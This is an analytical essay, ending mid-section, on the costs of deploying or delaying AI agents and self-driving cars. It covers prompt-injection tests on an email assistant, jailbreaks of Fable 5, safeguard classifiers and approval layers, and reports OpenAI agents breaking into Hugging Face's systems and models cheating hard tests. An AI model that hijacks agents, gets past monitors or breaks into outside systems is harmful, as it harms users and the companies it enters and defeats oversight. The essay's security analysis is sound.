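Unlike the product histories, Irarrázaval's public challenge includes a count of failed attacks. Strangers emailed an OpenClaw assistant and tried to make it reveal a secret file, and none of more than 6,000 emails worked. If each email had the same independent chance *q* of working, the chance that 6,000 would all fail would be (1 − *q*)^6,000. This is below 5% when *q* is above 0.05%, so the upper limit on *q* is 0.05% with 95% confidence.

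The emails weren't independent, though. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and someone whose idea doesn't work the first time will probably fail the next 19 times too. Counting the 2,000 senders instead of the emails raises the limit to 0.15%.

If either limit applied to the email company, deploying now would be better than waiting, however good the next model is. At a success rate of 0.15%, the company's 200 hostile messages a month would produce 0.3 successful attacks and a loss of $12,000, leaving a monthly net benefit of $38,000. Deploying today would then be worth 24 × $38,000 − $200,000 = $712,000, while waiting six months for a model that was certain to be immune would be worth 18 × $50,000 − $200,000 = $700,000.

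There are several reasons not to apply the results of Irarrázaval's email test to a company's agent. The assistant at first handled emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest of the batch, until Irarrázaval changed the setup. An earlier account, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), adds that the assistant began to skip emails altogether because they looked like injection attempts. A company's agent can't do that, because most of its mail comes from real customers.

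The assistant also had an unusually easy rule to follow, because no honest sender had any reason to ask for the secret file and it could refuse every request. The email company's agent, however, has to send invoices to people who ask for them and refuse only the impostors. Irarrázaval noticed that the attacks that came closest to succeeding, such as fake support tickets, looked like real business.

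Other tests gave far worse results. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which failed in 17.8% of single attempts in one of Anthropic's computer-use tests. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) summarises an experiment on a live copy of OpenClaw in which 24.6% of attacks succeeded. The rate rose to between 64% and 74% after attackers tampered with the agent's memory, identity files or skills.

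The challenge shows that a good model with a few lines of instructions can withstand a crowd of mostly casual attackers who get no replies. This is real progress, and it made Irarrázaval less worried about prompt injection. But the gap between 0.05% and 24.6% comes largely from who attacks and what they can access, so the company has to decide which case is closer to its own.

### What early use brought

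The flaws in these products are much better documented than the benefits. A Gartner survey found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or put AI first in their work, and that about 11% didn't know what their own department had spent on it in 2025. These figures measure adoption, not productivity, but an organisation that doesn't know its costs can't tell whether an agent was worth the money. The benefits of AI browsers may have been modest so far. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* that agents still weren't very good at browsing by themselves, so a company that followed Gartner's advice for a year may not have given up much.

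The decision depends heavily on how much the agent would save. If the email company suffered one successful attack every 40 months, its expected loss would be $1,000 a month. Installation, spread over 24 months, costs another $8,300 a month. The agent would then be worth deploying if it saved more than about $9,300 a month, which the company could check by timing its staff for a few weeks. With one successful attack a month, the agent would need to save more than $48,000 a month.

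Developers learned from early users. When OpenAI retired Atlas, it said it was using what it had learned from the browser to improve the one inside ChatGPT, and its employee James Sun thanked the users "who took a leap of faith". OpenAI also learned from the mistakes of a competing browser, Comet. According to Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Atlas launched with several protections that Brave had recommended after its research on Comet.

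Comet's first users therefore bore a risk that made Atlas safer for other people. Mariotti's model describes this incentive to let someone else go first. A deployer benefits from what developers learn whether or not it took part, but nobody else will learn about its own work for it. Irarrázaval learned that batches of email affect each other, that a flood of messages can get an account suspended and that reading hostile mail costs money. He could hardly have learned all of this from a system card.

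Atlas users also had to switch within about 30 days, and their bookmarks didn't transfer automatically. That is a minor inconvenience for one person, but a company that had trained its staff on Atlas and written procedures around it would have had to redo much of that work after less than ten months.

### Narrow permissions and human approval

Most of the fixes in these cases changed what the AI system could do without changing the model. Cline removed its bot. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. Atlas had a logged-out mode from the start, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. The Comet attack should fail against an agent in this mode, because the agent would have no open mailbox to read.

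In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured what human approval adds to OpenClaw's defenses. They ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six different models, with and without a layer that checks each action before it is carried out. The layer lets known safe actions through, compares the rest with 35 rules, uses a program to assess what the instruction is for, and asks a person about anything risky. OpenClaw withstood 17% to 83% of the scenarios without the layer, depending on the model, and 19% to 92% with it.

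The approval layer halved the share of attacks that got through with the best model but barely changed it with the worst. It stopped at most eight severe attacks that had got past OpenClaw alone, or 17% of the scenarios, while the gap between the best and worst models was 66 percentage points. Switching to a better model that was already available would have helped a company using one of the weaker models far more than adding approvals. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) notes that the layer's rules also miss disguised commands.

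Approval suits an email agent better, because most of its actions are harmless and the dangerous ones are easy to list. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend that an agent always ask for approval right before it sends an email. The email company could have an employee approve only the replies that carry customer records or go to a new address. If those are 5% of 6,300 replies a month and each takes two minutes to check, the work would take about ten hours a month and cost perhaps $500.

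If the employee catches 80% of the successful attacks, the monthly loss falls from $40,000 to $8,000 and the monthly net benefit rises from $10,000 to $41,500. The better model the company hoped for at month 6 would bring only $34,000 a month without approvals. Deploying today with approvals is worth 24 × $41,500 − $200,000 = $796,000, compared with $700,000 for waiting for an immune model. The employee has to catch only about 61% of the attacks to match the better model's monthly benefit.

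The 80% is a guess. It assumes that someone is still reading carefully at the three-hundredth request of the month and that the data leaves by email. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot couldn't send email, because the software that displayed its answers contacted the internet automatically. An employee who approved every outgoing message would not have seen the leak. Before relying on approvals, the company has to find every route by which the agent's output can leave, including links and images in the drafts its staff open.

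## Releases that were held back: Recall, Siri and Claude Mythos

Sometimes the developer delays a release, and its customers have to wait. Microsoft kept selling Copilot while researchers looked for ways to hijack it, but in June 2024 it withdrew another AI product, Recall, five days before the planned launch. Apple postponed a new version of its assistant Siri. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back models that were unusually good at hacking.

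### Microsoft's Recall

Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search everything they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 for a new line of PCs due on 18 June. Less than three weeks earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another goal, much as Gates had in 2002.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont tried an early copy and found that Recall stored the text from its pictures in an ordinary, unencrypted database in the user's own folder. Any malicious program running on the PC could copy it. Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, published a tool that did this. On 13 June Microsoft took Recall out of the launch. It released the feature on 25 April 2025, ten months later than planned, with a different design:

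| Design in May 2024 | Design at release |
|---|---|
| On by default | Off until the user turns it on, and removable |
| Open to anyone using the signed-in PC | Asks for a face, fingerprint or PIN before it opens |
| Database readable by the user's other programs | Encrypted database, with keys in the PC's security chip, processed in an isolated part of memory |
| Recorded passwords and card numbers like any other text | A filter tries to leave them out |

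The encryption stopped the simple copying that Hagenah's tool relied on, but the filter was less reliable. When Tom's Hardware tried a preview in December 2024, Recall skipped the payment pages of two online shops but recorded a card number typed into a text editor. Beaumont tested Recall again around its release and found that anyone who knew the PIN could still read the user's history. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots by default on Windows to keep users' conversations out of Recall.

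Microsoft spent the ten-month delay mostly on improving Recall's design rather than its AI model. The new storage limits what other programs can do, whereas the filter only makes a leak less likely. Recall was therefore clearly safer against the original attack, though nobody has measured by how much. Users probably lost little by going without one search tool for that time. Microsoft could have avoided even that loss by letting outsiders test the design before it announced a release date.

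### Apple's personalised Siri

In June 2024 Apple promised a Siri that could use the contents of a person's messages and emails, see what was on the screen and act inside apps. In Apple's example, a user asks when their mother's flight lands, and Siri finds the flight in an email and looks up its status. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 that autumn. In March 2025 it postponed them, saying they were taking longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year".

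In interviews that June, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said that a first version worked but made too many mistakes to meet Apple's standards, so the company had moved to a new architecture. Bloomberg had reported in March that the features worked properly only two thirds to 80% of the time.

The day after the postponement, Willison wrote that he had a hunch the real reason was security, because an assistant that reads private messages and can act on them is an ideal target for prompt injection. Apple didn't give this reason, so it remains speculation. Federighi's explanation would be enough by itself, since few people would rely on an assistant that failed one time in four. But Willison described the danger accurately whatever Apple's motive was, because the new Siri would have the same access and permissions as the email company's agent.

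Apple was waiting for a better model and architecture. In January 2026, 19 months after the first announcement, Apple and Google said Google's Gemini models would help power the new Siri, which they expected later that year. Apple never released the 2024 version and published no attack success rate for it, so outsiders have no baseline for judging whether the delay made Siri safer.

The delay did Apple more harm because it had already advertised the features. Within two weeks of the postponement, customers sued for false advertising, arguing that they had bought phones for features that didn't exist. Shareholders sued in June, and Apple also withdrew a television advertisement. A deployer that promises customers an AI service before testing the model takes a similar risk, because waiting can then harm it as well as going ahead.

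### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Recall and Siri could have exposed their own users to attack, whereas Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview mainly because users might harm other people with it. Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing*, which says that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Ozment and Schechter had earlier found that OpenBSD's old code became safer only slowly.

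Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also needed time to develop safeguards against misuse, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but hoped to release models of the same class eventually.

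The restriction made sense only if Mythos Preview could do things that other available models couldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The lead is mostly in writing working attacks on known flaws. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports a clear improvement.

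Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws on record across 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but these organisations had also started spending far more on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

Others doubted that there was any lead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that, in third-party tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed just as good at finding bugs and writing attacks. Epoch AI thinks some comparisons with the ordinary GPT-5.5 were misleading, because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum score. Even on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic had only months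 before other companies caught up, and Anthropic itself estimated 6 to 12 months in June. Holding back a model gains nothing once attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere, so Anthropic couldn't have waited indefinitely for perfect safeguards.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), counts more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

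The results were much weaker for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as both real and serious, which suggests about 3,900 in total. After more than six weeks, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, which is about 2% of all the serious flaws the model had probably found.

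Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that developers had patched almost none of the flaws. Anthropic explained that maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Schneier also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details of the flaws. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the numbers.

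Companies using the publicly available Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, so access to the best model wasn't the main obstacle to fixing flaws. Anthropic says the work went faster mostly because the companies were fixing their own software and didn't have to go through volunteers. The restricted period helped organisations with engineers ready to make repairs much more than it helped others.

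On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, so most defenders were waiting along with the potential attackers.

### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Anthropic released a model of the same class on 9 June, nine weeks after restricting Mythos Preview. Trusted partners received it as Claude Mythos 5, and the public received a version with extra safeguards, Claude Fable 5. This approach resembles Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause before deploying widely.

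The underlying model had become more dangerous during the wait, so any gain in safety had to come from the safeguards. In Anthropic's test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 70.8% of the time and Mythos 5 without safeguards 88.4%. Opus 4.8, the best Claude model then on general sale, succeeded 8.8% of the time.

The safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which can block it. Opus 4.8 usually answers the blocked requests instead. An attacker who fails to get past the safeguards therefore has roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, which anyone could already use.

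Anthropic deliberately set the system to block many harmless requests too. At launch, Anthropic said the system was triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. For the email company, that data would include its customers' mail.

Before the launch, several groups tried to get the model to help with hacking. A universal jailbreak would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once, while a narrow one unlocks a single task. Some testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same safeguards:

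| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours | Answers to single hacking questions |
| AISI | Fable 5 | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete one |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 version | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 version | Five days adapting an earlier method | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks |
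| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 version | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the new safeguards were better than the old ones. The same automated attacker completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, and 73% with Opus 4.7. The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or go back a step after the system blocked them.

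AISI's results are less reassuring. Its testers made progress within hours and were still improving their attack when Anthropic released the model. They warned against comparing this result with their other tests because they had little time and had to adapt their methods. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports, though, that AISI had earlier found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. AISI had not found a jailbreak that broad for Fable 5 in the first few days of testing.

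It is hard to tell why Anthropic decided to end the wait. On 2 June it said that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it called its safeguards robust enough for general release. Neither the April announcement nor the June one had set a standard for the safeguards to meet. Anthropic's system card does state an expectation that the safeguards should survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, but this appeared on the day of the launch. If Anthropic had published a standard in April, outsiders could have judged whether the safeguards had met it or Anthropic had lowered it.

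The delay kept a much better model from most customers for nine weeks. According to Anthropic's launch post, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 updated a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic picked this example, and few customers have a task like it. But customers who waited paid 60% less per token for Fable 5 than the partners had paid for Mythos Preview.

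### The disputed jailbreaks

People claimed to have broken the safeguards almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots in which Fable 5 seemed to give information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, replied that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It said Pliny's prompts had got past the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. That distinction matters because the classifiers are the protection against the most serious misuse.

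The second claim had far greater consequences. Amazon researchers found that Fable 5 would identify flaws in a piece of code if they reworded a refused request to look like a request for repairs. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the government about this on Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies also called officials. On Friday afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

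Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, agreed that the response was excessive. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports her view that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness without making the model worse for defenders, who need AI to repair code. About 100 security professionals signed a letter calling on the government to lift the controls.

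A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and could have avoided the shutdown by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. An administration official said that other companies' models didn't pose the same threat because they hadn't reached the level of Mythos.

Anthropic had the better argument about this particular finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The government's general concern was more reasonable, because a jailbreak that did unlock the full abilities of Mythos could do great harm before anyone noticed. But the government had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

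Anthropic has since proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever its other ratings. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

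On this scale, the same model becomes less dangerous to release as its competitors improve, even if its safeguards stay the same. That gives its developer a reason to wait that the email company doesn't have, because a hijacked email agent does no less harm when other companies' agents become easier to hijack.

### Eighteen days without the model

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 full days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Since weaker models could do everything Amazon had shown, this second wait probably did very little to make the public safer.

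The interruption could also happen again. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively. Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman write that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Customers who had adopted the model quickly were the worst affected. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the reviewer's software project "stopped in its tracks" because the Opus models were much less accurate at it. If the email company had been running its agent on Fable 5, with the original figures, it would have lost $30,000 worth of the agent's work and avoided about $24,000 in expected losses from attacks. The net cost would have been only $6,000, but the company would suddenly have needed people to answer the mail.

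It could have reduced this cost by keeping a second model tested and ready. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a company that had already checked its instructions and permissions with Opus 4.8 could have switched back the same evening. This is a reason to keep the old setup for a while after an upgrade, especially when the new model is the first of its kind.

Anthropic later relaxed some of its restrictions. It says Fable 5.1, released in September, allows some searches for software flaws that Fable 5 blocked. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals, so that people with a legitimate reason could use its strongest models with fewer blocks. A company that found Fable 5 too restrictive in June might reasonably have waited for these changes, which made the product more useful but no more resistant to attack.

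Anthropic intended this delay to stop its customers from attacking others, not to protect them from prompt injection. A classifier that recognises requests for malware does little to protect a company whose agent reads an email containing malicious instructions. Mythos 5 itself had done badly in the browser tests. When a developer holds back a model "for safety", a deployer should therefore ask whether the delay is meant to protect deployers or potential victims of misuse.

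### OpenAI's pause before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after AI agents in one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the pause included part of the training for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra hadn't been involved in the break-in. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems better and monitor them more closely. It held back a larger training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still on hold when it published the post.

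Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety policy. In tests by experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a file. OpenAI therefore had to reduce the risk that a user might ask Astra to attack someone, and the risk that Astra might do so without being asked, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had.

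OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access for defenders later. Anthropic, by contrast, had kept its whole model from the public in April. Businesses could use Astra for email or accounting while OpenAI kept testing the dangerous abilities. Restricting a model this way is similar to a business deploying one with narrow permissions, and most customers lose very little.

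OpenAI reported improvements on both risks. Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks aimed at hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, with very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

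The second result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran. If Astra passed all of 20 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, whereas 2,000 passes would put it below 0.15%. OpenAI also designed the test after an incident it knew well, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of cheating without becoming trustworthy in general.

The pause can't be credited with all of the improvement either. OpenAI says new training methods made Astra refuse more harmful requests, and it might have introduced those methods without pausing. The two weeks mainly made the training itself safer. The loss to customers is hard to estimate because OpenAI missed no announced release date.

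They did have to accept a new kind of interruption. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions while it works and stops anything that looks unauthorised, and it admits this will sometimes stop legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but in software that a company has built on the model, the task stops. An email agent could therefore halt halfway through a reply at night, and the company would need an alert and someone to respond to it before the customer noticed.

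## Self-driving cars: an estimate of the cost of waiting

It is hard to say what customers lost while Anthropic and OpenAI held back their models. The fullest published estimate of the harm caused by a delay concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated how many people would die on the roads while regulators waited for the cars to improve.

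More than 37,000 people had died on American roads the year before, and human error contributes to over 90% of crashes. Kalra and Groves compared three policies, in which regulators let the public use self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. A car that is 10% safer causes 10% fewer deaths per mile.

### How the model works

The model calculates road deaths year by year, with and without self-driving cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list what the user has to specify:

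- how many miles people would drive without self-driving cars, and how much safer ordinary cars will become
- when self-driving cars go on sale, how quickly they spread, and whether they make people travel more
- how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road get the improvements

Leaving out some details, the deaths in a given year are:

deaths = miles × [(1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *h*₀ × (1 − *s*)]

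Here *a* is the share of miles that self-driving cars drive, *h* is the death rate per mile for human drivers that year, *h*₀ is today's human rate, and *s* is how much safer the self-driving cars are. Even near-perfect cars save few lives while few people use them. If self-driving cars drive a quarter of all miles, are 60% safer, and human drivers haven't improved, deaths fall by 15%.

Adoption takes decades because most people keep their old cars for years and many distrust new technology. Safety improves with miles driven because a developer can use what one car encounters to improve the software in all of them. The software should therefore improve faster with a large fleet than with the small test fleets of 2017.

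Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 scenarios with different assumptions about these inputs. They stress that the model doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. A policy that does better in all 500 scenarios is robust to the assumptions they tried, but it could still do worse in a scenario they left out.

### Half a million lives

According to RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), the 10% policy could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, compared with waiting for cars that are 75% or 90% safer. The study, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), found that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions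 in the long term. In many of the long-term cases, it saved over half a million more lives.

One pair of scenarios, from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), shows where such a number comes from:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
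| Cars drive 80% of all miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

People adopt the cars faster after the late launch because they trust them more, but this doesn't make up for starting 20 years later.

Kalra's husband had worked on Google's driverless car project and was running a robotics start-up, Nuro, when RAND published the study. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies influenced the work. Anyone can also rerun the model with other assumptions.

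### If the cars improve without being on the road

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that self-driving cars need wide use to improve quickly. A simplified version of RAND's two scenarios shows why. Suppose human drivers would cause 40,000 deaths a year for the next 50 years. Self-driving cars' share of miles rises steadily to 80%, taking 40 years after an early launch and 30 years after a late one. The cars start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily until they are 90% safer, and every car gets each improvement.

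| When cars become 90% safer | Lives saved by launching now | Lives saved by waiting until then |
|---|---|---|
| After 15 years if launched now, 20 if not | 840,000 | 432,000 |
| After 20 years either way | 821,000 | 432,000 |
| After 10 years either way | 853,000 | 720,000 |
| After 5 years either way | 861,000 | 864,000 |
| After 3 years either way | 863,000 | 922,000 |

The first row uses the dates from RAND's pair. Both totals are about a quarter lower than RAND's, probably because travel grows in RAND's scenario, but the ratio between the two totals is almost the same.

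In the second row, launching the cars no longer helps them improve, but an early launch saves only 19,000 fewer lives than in the first row. So the five years that learning saves in RAND's pair of scenarios hardly matter by themselves. The assumption that launching helps the cars improve matters because it determines how long the wait lasts. If developers can build a near-perfect car in five years using test tracks, simulations and small fleets, waiting saves as many lives as launching early. If they can do it in three, waiting saves more.

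Waiting saves more lives in the last row only because people adopt a near-perfect car faster. If adoption took 40 years after either launch, waiting three years would save 778,000 lives, but launching now would always save more. A car that is 10% safer than a human driver saves lives from the start, even if it never improves.

Kalra and Groves found no scenario in which waiting saved more lives in the long term. In the scenarios most favorable to waiting, the two policies saved about the same number of lives, but these scenarios required the cars to improve rapidly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

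The assumption would matter far more for a car that was still worse than a human driver. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told Congress that some policymakers might allow such cars if developers used early deployment to improve them rapidly. She compared these cars to teenage drivers, who need practice to become safe and endanger other people while they get it. Similarly, the company could justify switching on the email agent that loses $10,000 a month only by what it would learn.

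### The risk of a backlash

Groves worried that people might turn against the technology after the first deaths. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes him saying it might "get put on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought a major backlash could cause the most deaths of all, and that the best policy was probably somewhere between the 10% standard and near-perfection. The study also ends by recommending a middle ground, which is more cautious than readers might expect from its headline numbers.

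In one row of the simplified example, cars become 90% safer after ten years. Suppose that in this case an early launch might cause a backlash that immediately kept the cars off the road for 20 years, while a launch after ten years carried no such risk. Waiting would then be better if the chance of a backlash was above 32%.

The best test so far is Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her along the road. According to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Cruise also made things worse for itself, since California's regulators accused it of misleading them about the crash.

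But the backlash didn't stop the technology, let alone freeze it for 20 years. Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, was running driverless taxis in the same city. It drove 13.5 million miles there without a driver in 2024, the year after the crash. In Los Angeles it went from 140,000 miles in 2023 to 5 million in 2024. Waymo might have grown even faster without the Cruise crash, or the crash might have helped it gain Cruise's customers.

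Regulators can also respond more narrowly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because three had driven into closed construction zones and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Although the state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", it still allowed them on ordinary streets. Within days, Waymo recalled its software for two related faults (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), though another report put the number at 3,871.

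### Who bears the risk

RAND's model counts total deaths, so a policy that saves ten passengers and kills nine cyclists comes out as a gain of one life. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises this objection and suggests that society might reject a policy that reduced total deaths but killed more cyclists. Even if every group is safer on average, a self-driving car may kill someone a human driver would not have hit.

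By Waymo's own count, its cars have had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. These figures suggest that, so far, Waymo's passengers haven't gained at the expense of people outside the car.

That doesn't settle whether a company may run the experiment without asking. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an argument that a drug company can't justify skipping the rules for trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the case for safer cars compelling. The drug comparison supports regulating early use more than banning it, since regulators allow trials of unproven drugs, in stages and on few people at first. But unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians haven't agreed to take part.

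### Measuring safety before release

All of RAND's policies assume that someone can tell when a car is 10%, 75% or 90% safer. Kalra told Congress that nobody had a proven, practical way to do this before the cars were in wide use. A driving test shows only that a car has basic skills. Deaths are too rare to count in trials, because human drivers cause only 1.12 per 100 million miles.

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* calculates that a car would have to drive 482 million kilometres (about 300 million miles) without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver. A small advantage would take much more driving to prove. A fleet that was 10% safer would have to drive more than 20 billion miles to have an even chance of showing it from deaths with 95% confidence. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, but using injury data would still require over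 300 million miles. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, six years after opening its service to the public.

Regulators in 2017 therefore couldn't have applied the 10% policy with any confidence, because they would have had to release the cars widely to confirm that they met it. A larger safety advantage takes far fewer miles to confirm. This is a practical argument for a stricter standard, and RAND's death counts don't account for it.

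Kalra proposed releasing the cars in phases. At the time, manufacturers could sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year under each exemption from federal safety rules, and they wanted the limit raised to as many as 100,000. She suggested starting with a small number and raising the limit once the cars had proved safe on the road. In the meantime, developers could run pilots in limited areas and share their crash data.

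### Waymo's record

Waymo did expand in roughly this way, starting in Phoenix in 2020 and adding a few cities at a time. Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published percentages:

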